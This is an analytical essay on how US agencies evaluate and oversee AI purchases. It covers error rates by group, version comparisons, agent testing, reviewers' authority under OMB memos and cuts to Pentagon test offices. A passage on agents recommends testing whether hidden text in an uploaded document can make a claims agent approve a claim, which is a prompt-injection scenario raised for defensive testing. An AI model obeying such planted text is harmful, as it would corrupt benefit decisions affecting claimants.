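A system can be equally accurate for every group and still be unfair, so a vendor that shows equal accuracy has not proved its system is fair. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that predicts reoffending with the same error rate for Black and white people, but whose errors label Black people high risk and white people low risk. A reviewer should therefore ask for the rate of each type of error in each group. In the benefits office, this means finding out whose eligible claims the model puts in the "looks ineligible" pile.

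Three participants in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* said vendors had denied requests for accuracy figures broken down by group. An agency can often calculate these figures itself if it has its own test claims, knows which group each claimant belongs to, and has enough claims from each group. According to Zick and colleagues, basic checks of this kind take only limited statistical expertise.

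Noticing that a system is predicting the wrong thing takes more expertise. Zick and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocates health care according to how ill people are, with their past use of care as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm might predict use accurately for every group and still give too little care to people who had trouble getting it in the past, because they used less of it. A table of accuracy by group would not reveal the problem. A reviewer has a fair chance of finding it by asking in plain words what the model was trained to predict and how that differs from what the agency wants to know.

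### New versions and changing claims

When a vendor replaces a model, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine where the results differ. Suppose the old claims model sorted 940 of 1,000 test claims correctly and the new one sorts 950 correctly. The new version might have corrected 40 of the old one's errors and made 30 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly a quarter of the time, so the agency does not have strong evidence of an improvement. It should also read the claims behind the 30 new errors. If most of them come from people with irregular work histories, service to those claimants has become worse even though overall accuracy on the test has risen.

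GSA faces this problem on a larger scale with USAi, its chat platform, which offers models from several companies. More than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026). GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models and compare the results over time. They consider this critical for deciding whether new versions justify their prices, which are often much higher. They also said they were testing products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts. GAO did not publish the tests or the scores, so its account does not show how well the tests predict performance in an agency's own work.

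An office can work out for itself whether a new version is worth the money. If the new claims model costs $3,000 per 10,000 claims instead of $1,000 and gets 100 more right, the office pays $20 for each additional correct claim. That is good value if correcting a mistake takes $40 of an examiner's time. But the 100 extra claims are the same one-point gain that might be due to chance, so the office should run a larger test before agreeing to triple the price.

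USAi's results cannot replace tests of this kind. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. A general test can show that a model follows instructions poorly or is easy to manipulate, which would rule it out for most uses, but not that it handles disability claims well.

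Agencies may get better shared methods for evaluating AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation will help GSA develop evaluation methods for USAi. The plans include guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterward. GSA added that the center would help it choose and interpret benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and that the two agencies would write checklists for others to use. These should help reviewers, though someone at each agency will still have to collect the test cases.

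Performance can also change when the model stays the same. For example, Zick and colleagues describe new medical guidance that lowers the age for cancer screening. A tumor detection system would then receive scans from younger patients, which may differ from the scans it was trained on. A reviewer should know which changes in law, policy or the economy would alter the cases a system receives, and ask for a new test when such a change happens.

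Between such events, the office could take a random sample of claims each month and have examiners decide them without seeing the model's output. People tend to rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, so if examiners see the model's answer first, their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. With 200 sampled claims a month and a true accuracy of about 95%, measured accuracy could easily move by two or three points by chance. A reviewer who does not expect this will raise false alarms, and after a few of those the program office may stop listening.

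### Unfamiliar input

Every system eventually receives input its developers did not plan for. FEMA staff expected their damage-assessment model to do worse in unfamiliar regions, and they could have checked by testing it on a region the vendor had left out of the training data. The benefits office could run the same kind of test with unusual claims, such as those involving handwritten forms, foreign medical records, rare diseases or missing pages.

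For each of these, a reviewer wants to know whether the system gives a wrong answer or passes the case to a person. A model that is wrong about 20% of rare diseases may be safe if it refers nearly all of them to an examiner, but it is much less safe if it sorts them as confidently as a routine back injury. If the system reports a confidence score, the reviewer can check it against the results. The model's answers should be right for about 90% of the claims it scores as 90% certain.

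A reviewer assessing a large language model can cite GSA's new contract clause. The vendor must use reasonable efforts to train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, Will reported. The benefits office could test the second requirement by removing a key document from each of 100 old claims and counting how often the model points out the gap.

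### Agents that take actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems as it does so. It might request medical records, update a claimant's file and send a letter, where a simpler system would only sort the claim. The reviewer therefore has to judge the system's actions as well as its conclusions.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only 82% of tasks without an error, assuming the errors are independent and it corrects none of them. Many agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the reviewer should not rely on this calculation. The office needs to test each task from start to finish several times, because an agent may take a different route on each attempt.

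The test also has to cover side effects. An agent might reach the right decision on a claim after emailing the claimant's records to the wrong clinic. A reviewer should ask which systems the agent can read and change, which actions need a person's approval, and which the office can undo. Before the agent handles real claims, someone should also test whether hidden text in an uploaded document can make it approve a claim.

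Published benchmarks offer only limited help. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that used realistic public-sector tasks, had those tasks form connected processes, and reported cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% reported cost, which can differ between agents by orders of magnitude, and about 2% reported fairness.

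Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers. Its labels agreed poorly with those of human readers on whether a benchmark tested a connected process, so the count for that criterion is rough. Agreement was much better for cost and fairness. The survey would also miss tests that companies or agencies have not published. A benchmark that fails some of the criteria can still provide information about an agent's general ability, and the researchers advise officials to treat each missing criterion as a limit on what they can conclude from the score.

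They also point out that researchers who studied past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A test of the claims agent should therefore cover what happens when a claimant answers its letter by saying that the records belong to someone else.

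### Two federal purchases that lacked experts

VA's Automated Decision Support effort, a real counterpart to the hypothetical claims model, uses machine learning, computer vision and language processing to assess veterans' benefits claims. Officials told GAO that limited technical expertise made it hard for them to write effective evaluation factors. They said VA needs the right experts involved at the award stage to choose the vendors best able to speed up benefits.

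The forgery tool shows why this is difficult. A factor that gives credit for "demonstrated accuracy" would reward a vendor for scoring 95% on data it chose itself. A better factor would give credit for the share of forgeries a tool catches on the agency's own test claims while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of genuine ones. Whoever writes that factor has to know that there is a trade-off between missing forgeries and wrongly flagging genuine claims, and that wrong flags matter more when forgeries are rare.

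The other case is the Homeland Security system for detecting unusual network activity, where trouble getting access to experts delayed acquisition work. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which uses the system, told GAO that they rely on such experts after award to oversee the vendor and make sure the system detects threats efficiently. Nearly all network activity is harmless, so false alarms are an even bigger problem than with forged records. If one event in 10,000 were an attack, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would raise more than 500 false alarms for every attack it caught. An overseer who did not know this could easily accept a vendor's accuracy figure while analysts received more alerts than they could handle.

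Both accounts come from the officials themselves. GAO did not report that VA chose the wrong vendor or that the cybersecurity agency missed an attack, and it did not say how long the delays lasted.

### How deep the knowledge must go

Zick and colleagues argue for deep expertise. They examined two checklists for government AI purchases, one from Canada's directive on automated decisions and one from the World Economic Forum, and talked with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that only an AI expert can complete the technical parts. A checklist can help such an expert avoid mistakes, but it does not enable an official without that expertise to judge an AI system.

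To find out where a non-expert might go wrong, researchers asked a Harvard machine learning lab to think of ways a vendor could obey the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement as narrowly as possible. For example, a vendor could claim that its model was too complex to explain, and an official might not know that a simpler model can sometimes do the job equally well. Or a vendor of a tool that decides who gets a vaccine first could supply the age, race and sex of the people in its training data but omit how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. The table would look complete to the official, who would accept it. Because the lab brainstormed these tricks, the exercise shows that they are possible but not how often vendors try them or officials fall for them.

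The alternative is for the official to have a broad understanding of AI and call on specialists when needed. M-25-22 has agencies convene a mixed team for AI purchases, which fits this approach because no single member has to know everything, though OMB does not argue for it outright.

There are good practical arguments for this approach. Experts are scarce, and an agency that insisted on one for every purchase would leave many purchases unreviewed. Simple questions also expose many weak claims. A reviewer without a machine learning degree can notice that 21 of 39 vendors gave no results. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that how the AI solved the problem mattered, not how it worked or was programmed. It is reasonable to ignore the programming, but the only way to find out whether a system solves the problem is to test it, and a reviewer who avoids all technical detail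 cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

The disagreement is largely about whether a generalist will know when to ask for help. Zick and colleagues say that a checklist can make procurement staff aware of what they do not know. But officials in governments with expert units told them that it was difficult to get agencies to seek help, even when the experts tried to be approachable. If an agency leaves each program office to decide when to call its specialists, the offices with the weakest systems may never do so.

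On this evidence, broad technical literacy supported by specialists can be enough under two conditions. First, the official must be able to do arithmetic like that for the forgery tool and recognize when a plausible answer does not settle the question. Second, a specialist should join automatically for high-impact systems, early enough to help write the solicitation. The work could then be divided as follows.

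| Subject | What the official must be able to judge | What a specialist can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Whether the cases resemble the agency's own, and who chose them | Look for overlap with the training data; design the sample |
| Errors | Which mistakes harm whom, and how many are tolerable | Calculate error rates and intervals; look for hidden causes |
| Updates | Which changes call for a new test | Run both versions on the same cases; set up monthly monitoring |
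| Unfamiliar input | Which unusual cases matter most | Build the test set; check the confidence scores |
| Agents | Which actions need a person's approval | Test permissions; try to trick the agent |
| Price | What an additional correct decision is worth | Estimate the cost per completed task |

Seven officials who participated in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* thought that vendors should be responsible for monitoring and audits. The vendor knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Four other participants had evaluated systems themselves. One worked in a department that had bought a gunshot detection system. The vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff developed their own metrics.

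An outside specialist can also have conflicts of interest, for example from working for AI vendors. Zick and colleagues expect that governments will eventually need a body to certify AI experts, as happens in other inspection professions. Until then, an official can ask a specialist to explain a conclusion in plain words, describe what evidence would change it, and share enough of the data and method for someone else to repeat the work.

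The official cannot leave it to a technical specialist to decide what is good enough. Several of the city employees wanted clear thresholds for accuracy and error rates, but the groups that write model procurement language deliberately leave those to each city. A specialist can estimate that the forgery tool would flag 490 honest claimants for every 190 forgeries, and that a stricter setting would spare 300 of those claimants but miss 40 more forgeries, but choosing between the two settings is a policy decision. The official should get someone accountable for the program to make that choice in writing before the test results show which threshold the preferred vendor can meet.

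## Standing to challenge a program office

Suppose the benefits office did write a threshold into its contract, requiring the claims model to correctly sort at least 90% of claims from people with irregular work histories. The agency tests the model on 400 such claims, and it sorts 312 (78%) correctly. The reviewer can show that the model missed the threshold, but the program office can still put it into use.

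The program office controls the money, so a retest comes out of its budget, and its manager can reply that the budget is spent. It also controls the schedule. If it sends out a long test report on Thursday for comment by Monday, most reviewers will not finish reading it. Its staff talk to the vendor every week, so they hear about faults and promised fixes that the reviewer may never learn of. None of this requires bad faith, since a manager who has many problems to deal with and has promised the deputy secretary a smaller backlog by spring will put off any problem that cannot delay the launch.

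### A required signature

If a purchase needs an official's signature, the official can hold it up by not signing. This power is stronger when the purchase cannot go ahead without approval, because the program office then has to justify the purchase. If the purchase can go ahead after a set period without a response, such as ten days, the official has to find the evidence and object in time.

The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), which Congress passed in December 2014, gives the chief information officers (CIOs) of most large federal agencies approval over IT contracts. GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) reports that, of 96 IT contracts picked at random from 10 agencies, CIOs had reviewed and approved 11 as OMB's guidance required. The other 85 were worth up to about $23.8 billion.

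Many CIOs probably never saw the contracts they were supposed to approve. The 22 agencies in the wider audit identified 78,249 IT contracts for fiscal year 2016, but GAO found another 31,493 that they had missed, or 29% of the total. Fourteen agencies had not involved their acquisition offices, which handle every contract, in the search. Seven gave staff no guidance on how to recognize IT. AI is at least as hard to spot, since it can come free with building-maintenance software.

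GAO made 39 recommendations and lists 38 as implemented. The open one is for the Treasury, which as of February 2024 could not show that its CIO or a delegate was reviewing purchases as required. The most promising fixes tie CIO approval to a step the program office cannot skip. At the Department of Agriculture, contracting officers may not issue an IT solicitation until the CIO's office has approved the purchase and supplied an approval number. The Small Business Administration's acquisition staff treat an IT package without approval as incomplete.

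The 38 closures do not prove that CIOs now see every IT purchase. GAO closed many of the recommendations because the agency had issued a new policy, though some agencies, including Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management, also supplied evidence of actual reviews. Agencies have also delegated much of the reviewing. VA's CIO reviews purchases of $15 million or more and leaves smaller ones to others. Treasury's threshold is $68 million for most purchases. Technology officers inside the bureaus review those below it, and they may answer to the same boss as the program office. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) credits attention from Congress with some improvement since 2014, but still describes senior oversight of IT as often ineffective and singles out CIOs.

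A signature can also become a weaker check when an official has too many purchases to review. Someone who must approve 1,000 a year has about two hours for each, even with no other work, and will sign many of them unread.

### Rank and reporting line

Rank affects which meetings an official attends and whether program managers return their calls. OMB requires the chief AI officer at larger agencies to hold a senior executive position or the equivalent. At other agencies, M-25-21 sets the minimum at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the government's main pay scale, so a GS-14 may have to object to a purchase that a more senior manager wants. M-24-10 (Young, 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*) had set that minimum at GS-15. It also required that AI be a primary part of the job at larger agencies, a condition that M-25-21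 dropped.

An official's boss settles disputes and writes the annual appraisal, so the reporting line can matter more than the grade. Both memos require the chief AI officer to be senior enough to deal regularly with leaders such as the deputy secretary, but neither specifies who the officer must report to. An official who reports to the CIO has little independence if the CIO's office is buying the model.

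Agencies can change reporting lines under pressure, as they have for CIOs. In January 2022 GAO noted that CIOs at 16 of the 24 largest agencies reported directly to the secretary or deputy secretary, up from 12. But a more senior reporting line does not determine what an official may decide. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) had found that none of the 24 agencies' policies fully addressed the CIO's role under federal law and guidance.

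Officials can also lose access to leaders without any change in rank. M-24-10 required AI governance boards to meet at least twice a year with the deputy secretary present. M-25-21 sets no minimum number of meetings, and a board that rarely meets may be no help to a reviewer facing a launch in six weeks.

### What a chief AI officer can stop

M-25-21 makes chief AI officers, along with their agencies, responsible for stopping high-impact AI that does not comply with the minimum practices, but it does not describe any order from the officer that a program office must obey. M-24-10 was more specific. It directed chief AI officers to set up controls with contracting, security and other officials to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI, and to help evaluate security authorizations. A system cannot run without that authorization, so the officer had a say in an approval the program office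 needed.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide that a use on OMB's list does not need the safeguards | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Independent evaluation | The agency must build it into a release process, such as the security authorization | The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk |
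| Poor test results | The agency should not use the AI unless tests show that it will deliver its benefits with the risks sufficiently reduced | The agency must plan how to reduce the risks, and must stop if it cannot do so properly |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions, if the chief AI officer certifies them |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer decides and may not delegate | The same |

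Both memos allow a waiver on the same two grounds and in the same words, so their texts don't support Langevin's view that the newer standard is more permissive. The change in the first row of the table probably matters more, because a program office that persuades an official to take its system off the list doesn't need a waiver.

Under the Department of the Interior's rules in *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), for example, program staff determine whether a purchase is high-impact, in coordination with an AI specialist from the CIO's office. The team may bring in privacy and civil rights officials early, among others. The first judgment therefore comes from the people who would have to do the extra work if the purchase were high-impact.

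Most of the chief AI officer's formal power under M-25-21 is the power to refuse exceptions. The officer can put a system back in the high-impact category, decline to certify a pilot, or deny or revoke a waiver. These powers work well against a program office that wants to skip a test, but less well against one that ran the test, got a bad result and wrote a plan to reduce the risk, because M-25-21 requires testing but sets no pass mark. In that case, the officer would have to argue that the plan is inadequate.

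### Promoting AI and policing it

The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, a fact sheet that accompanied the April 2025 memos, redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" instead of overseers of "layers of bureaucracy." It also tasked them with reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. The officers already had both roles under M-24-10, which told them to advocate AI's benefits inside the agency and to the public, so the fact sheet changed only the emphasis.

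There is a reasonable case for making the overseer an advocate. Delay harms people too, including disabled claimants who wait months for a decision, and an official whose only job is to find faults faces no consequences when a good system arrives late. Program offices are more likely to share early plans with someone who might help them. An official with a reputation for blocking purchases may not hear of one until the solicitation comes out.

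The case against combining the two roles is that the official may have to choose between them at a critical moment. An agency head who has announced an ambitious AI program will probably notice a cancelled launch before a prevented error. Bonuses can add to the pressure. McInerny and Brandon tell Interior's acquisition teams to explore recognition and bonuses for responsible risk acceptance that speeds up the work, so a reviewer who delays a purchase could cost colleagues a bonus. They propose no comparable reward for finding a serious fault.

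The fact sheet also said that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. That avoids duplication, but under the existing process only 11 of the 96 contracts in GAO's sample had reached the official who was supposed to approve them.

Congress has dealt with this conflict before by splitting an agency. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until a 1974 law abolished it and gave the regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Splitting every chief AI officer's job would be excessive, and at a small agency it would produce two part-time officials with even less influence. It would be enough to add a check on the decisions where the two roles conflict. The chief AI officer could keep promoting AI, but waivers and pilots for high-impact AI would also need the consent of a privacy or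 civil rights official. M-25-21 already has the officer coordinate with other officials on waivers, but the officer can overrule them.

### Independent access to test data

A reviewer who receives only the program office's summary can dispute only what is in it. Independent access means seeing the individual test results, including failed runs, and being able to run another test without the program office's permission. The reviewer can then use the 400 claims to show which claimants the model gets wrong, even if the overall score seems to give no grounds for objection.

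The law gives some testers this access, including the Pentagon's operational test office, which is entitled to the department records it considers necessary for its work. Most civilian reviewers depend on contract terms and internal policy, and often on the goodwill of the people they review. A July 2026 policy from the Department of Transportation (2026) gives the department's components up to six months to send its chief data and AI officer a list of their existing AI activities. The officer could therefore go six months without knowing all the AI the department runs, and even then would depend on the components to list everything.

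A reviewer can lose access to a vendor's results even if no one refuses to share them. The program office may take three weeks to answer each request, or the vendor may send results to an account that only program staff can open. The simplest protection is for the contract to name the reviewer as a recipient, so that both offices get the results on the same day.

### Protection from removal

People object less when they could lose their jobs for it. Inspectors general have some of the strongest formal protection among federal overseers. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one, but that requirement did not stop the president from dismissing more than a dozen of them without that notice in January 2025. A federal judge found in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs.

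Chief AI officers have no comparable protection under either OMB memo. The agency head chooses them and can replace them, and the agency only has to notify OMB within 30 days. Career civil servants can usually appeal if the agency fires them, but that does little to stop a manager from moving a reviewer who raises objections to another project and calling it a staffing decision.

Ordinary turnover can also weaken standing, because a reviewer whose influence came from one supportive boss may lose it when that boss leaves. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* covers 27 former holders of a job that agencies did not have to create until 2024, though the count doesn't show how many left under pressure. Turnover can happen at the top of the system too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*, reported the planned departure of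 the official whom OMB described as both federal CIO and chief AI officer.

### An outside audience

A program manager will take an objection more seriously if someone outside the agency may later ask about it. Congress provided that outside scrutiny with a scorecard that graded agencies twice a year on how well they carried out FITARA. One grade covered whether the CIO reported directly to the agency's top leaders. The number of agencies where the CIO did so rose from 12 to 16, probably partly because of the scorecard, though agencies may have had other reasons. A later scorecard previewed a category combining the CIO's reporting structure, budget and acquisitions, according to FedScoop's *One-third of agencies make gains in latest FITARA scorecard*.

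This kind of pressure works only while the audience keeps asking. GAO recommended that OMB develop standard measures for the IT portfolio reviews that FITARA requires. In September 2025, the recommendation was still open and OMB had no update.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish, as far as the law allows, a summary of each waiver and each finding that a listed use is not high-impact, with the justification. A reviewer can therefore ask the program office how its reasons will look in public. But the requirement covers exceptions to OMB's own safeguards, and does not clearly extend to waivers of rules that exist only in a department's policy, such as the prohibitions that Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now lift. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no notice to Congress or the public, no independent review by the privacy or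 civil rights offices, and no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any capable chief AI officer to find a justification that meets that condition.

The same directive narrowed the grounds on which Homeland Security's chief privacy officer can object to an AI system. The officer used to be responsible for ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them. Under the old wording, the officer could challenge a lawful system that left people with less privacy than before, which is harder to do under the new wording.

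Colleagues will soon stop sharing drafts with a reviewer who takes every disagreement to a congressional office.

### A record of being right

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compares the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between 1862 and 1928 to explain how government agencies gain influence beyond their formal powers. He argues that the Post Office and Agriculture won room to make their own policy because their officials convinced many different groups that they could do things nobody else could. This reputation made it politically risky for politicians to overrule them. Interior did not build such a reputation and stayed weaker.

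Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose most famous reviewer is Frances Kelsey. In 1960 Kelsey received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law then allowed the company to start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey blocked the sale by repeatedly telling the company that its safety evidence was incomplete, and during the delay doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The episode greatly strengthened the FDA's reputation, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency more power over new drugs. Kelsey needed both the authority to hold up the application and the technical judgment to see what was missing from it.

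An AI reviewer cannot count on such dramatic vindication. If the program office accepts an objection and fixes the model, nothing goes wrong and nobody can see what the reviewer prevented. The visible evidence that a reviewer was right comes mostly from objections the office ignored. The organizations Carpenter studied were also large and had decades to win supporters, while a reviewer may have two years and a handful of purchases.

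A partial solution is for reviewers to write down their predictions before each test. A new program manager can then see in a few minutes that, for example, eight of the ten failures a reviewer predicted occurred. The list must include the two false alarms, or it won't persuade anyone who was at the tests. Reviewers lose this kind of standing by raising trivial complaints as urgently as serious ones, and by approving systems they privately expect to fail.

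### A dispute over a failed test

The claims model, due to launch in six weeks, was 78% accurate on 400 claims. The 95% interval is about 74% to 82%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the model missed a 90% threshold. Of its 88 errors, 60 put eligible people in the "looks ineligible" pile. If the office receives 20,000 claims a month and 2,000 come from people with irregular work histories, the model would misplace about 300 of those people a month at the same error rate, even though they are eligible.

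**Private comment.** The reviewer first takes the 88 claims to the program office's technical lead, so the lead can look for mistakes in the test and the manager can correct the problem without having to defend it in front of superiors. Suppose they reread the claims and the result stands. The manager replies that the model is still 97% accurate overall and that examiners will catch its errors. The first point is true but does not satisfy the contract, which sets a separate threshold for this group. The reviewer proposes testing the second by mixing the 60 misplaced claims with ordinary ones and showing examiners the model's labels. The examiners catch 21 of the 60.

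**Written comment.** After a week without a decision, the reviewer sends the manager a two-page memo and copies the contracting officer, who can refuse to accept work that does not meet the contract. In the memo, the reviewer reports the results, quotes the contract term that the model failed to meet, and offers two options. The manager can have the model fixed and retested, or launch it without using it on irregular work histories. If the agency accepts the model without complaint, it may lose much of its leverage over the vendor.

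Federal offices often circulate important documents for clearance, and each office records whether it concurs. A formal non-concurrence is a recorded refusal to endorse the document. M-25-21 does not create such a procedure for AI, so the reviewer has to use whatever the agency has. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process is a useful model, because an employee can file a written non-concurrence and the official responsible for the document must respond in writing. The claims reviewer should keep the non-concurrence to one page and state what would change their mind, either a score of at least 90% on a fresh sample or a launch without the affected claims. The reviewer can also put these points in the impact assessment.

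At this stage the program office might try to rename the launch a pilot, which the chief AI officer can decline to certify.

The reviewer tells the manager that the dispute will go next to the chief AI officer and then to the deputy secretary, who chairs the governance board. It helps if both sides first agree on a single page of facts, so that they don't spend the meeting arguing about the test. The page shows that the program office could launch on time for 18,000 of its 20,000 monthly claims and have examiners handle the other 2,000 as they do now. A deputy secretary has good reason to accept that offer, and might never have heard of it if the reviewer had only demanded that the launch stop.

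The deputy secretary could still approve the full launch. The reviewer should then ask for the decision in writing, along with a monthly check of the affected claims. The reviewer can also go to the inspector general or Congress. Whistleblower law protects federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but generally not those who merely disagree with a lawful policy choice. A reviewer who stays in the job can use the monthly check to see whether the system misplaced 300 claimants, as forecast, and how many of those errors examiners corrected.

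## How cuts and reorganization affected two Pentagon oversight offices

The Pentagon's operational test office has much of what the benefits office's reviewer lacks, including a legal right to test records, direct access to the head of the department and an audience in Congress. But in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. A much smaller team promotes safe and trustworthy AI under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the department's senior AI official. In February 2026, three of its ten authorized positions were filled.

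### The operational test office

Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle. The office judges whether major weapons are ready for combat before they enter mass production, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The law, quoted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, requires the president to choose the director "without regard to political affiliation."

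These protections did not stop the secretary from shrinking the office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth limited it to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. He put its senior executives on leave and ordered that its contractor support end within seven days. He appointed Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office. Henninger, the Senate-confirmed director, took office almost ten months later, on 23 March 2026, according to the office's official biography.

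Accounts differ on how many people worked in the weapons testing office before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 civilian positions were filled. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* cites a defense official who put the staff at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. On either count, the new limit was less than half the existing civilian staff.

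The office later recovered some positions and had 45 by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It still had 45 in January 2026. The cyber program fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9, while the land warfare area fell from 19 to 4 and regained only one.

### Programs per position

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of programs on the office's oversight list each year, which allows a rough estimate of the workload.

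| | Programs on the list | Authorized civilian positions | Programs per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut (2024 list, May 2025 positions) | 265 | 126 | 2.1 |
| Smallest size (2025 list, June 2025 positions) | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| After partial recovery (2025 list, January 2026 positions) | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

By this measure, each position covered 1.8 times as many programs after the partial recovery as before the cut. But the staffing figures exclude military staff and contractors, and they include administrative staff and vacant positions. Dividing the 2024 list by only the 106 civilians at work gives 2.5 programs per person. The ratio also gives a new bomber the same weight as a minor upgrade that has nearly finished testing.

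A more serious problem is that the oversight office can improve its ratio of programs to positions by dropping programs. With the old list of 265 programs, each of the 45 positions would have covered 5.9. The list also shrank later than the staff. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), the Pentagon sent her a list of 251 programs in August 2025, and the oversight office removed 94 of them two days later. With 30 positions and 251 programs, each position would have covered more than eight.

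Some removals did not reduce oversight. GAO found that some programs had completed their tests, some had merged and others no longer existed. In other cases, the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the program. A short-staffed office has a reason to decide this more often, though GAO did not report that this happened.

### What the remaining staff could no longer do

The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they had taken on more programs, unfamiliar kinds of programs, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare. An officer who has spent ten years on ships can read the results of a radar-jamming test but may not notice that the jammer was tested only against outdated radars.

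The staff also lost access to data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, manages the department's raw test data, and a work stoppage on its contract disrupted access for about two months. Hegseth's memo had allowed the office to request new contractor support only after 60 days. The director's legal right to records was of little use while the staff could not reach the database. A cut in secure workspace also made it harder to review classified programs.

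The cut also lowered the rank of the office's deputy directors. They had been senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals in their dealings with the military services. GAO found that this rank put the office "on more equal standing" with the leaders of weapon programs (quoted by Senator Warren's office, 2026) and affected how relevant the services considered it. After the cut, action officers at grade GS-15, one level below the senior executives, became deputies in addition to their existing jobs, but they were not supervisors. The director told GAO of plans to make the deputy jobs senior supervisory positions, still at GS-15.

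The office also covers few programs that use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and new weapons. In February 2026 its list included 15 of about 110, or 14%. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers worried that the services could use the faster route to avoid tests that the law requires for major programs. The low coverage cannot all be attributed to the cut, because these programs fall outside the office's formal mandate and GAO gave no comparable figure for earlier years.

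Action officers had just lost colleagues and were likely to oppose the cuts, so their account is not neutral, but the staffing records support their complaint about workload. GAO also credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes. It made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly cover middle-tier programs, whether the office has enough control over its staffing and leadership positions, and whether the department should have its own test database.

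### The department's case for the cut

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant, nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He projected savings of more than $300 million a year. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told reporters that the decision would return the office to the role Congress intended and place more trust in the services.

This argument has some merit. The services run their own tests, and if a second team only repeats their work, troops wait longer for equipment they need and are in danger if they have to fight without it. In November 2025 Hegseth stated the trade-off openly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

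However, Congress created a separate office because the services want the weapons they test. The department has not published the review. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who had conducted the review, why the office needed exactly 30 civilians or where the savings would come from. Even at a generous $250,000 per position, eliminating 96 positions would save only $24 million a year. Most of the $300 million in savings would have to come from contracts and other spending, including the kind of support that gave the staff access to data.

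*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cut was partly due to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defense system. The official explanation does not include this reason.

Congress responded by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and had not submitted the report by May 2026.

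### Responsible AI under the CDAO

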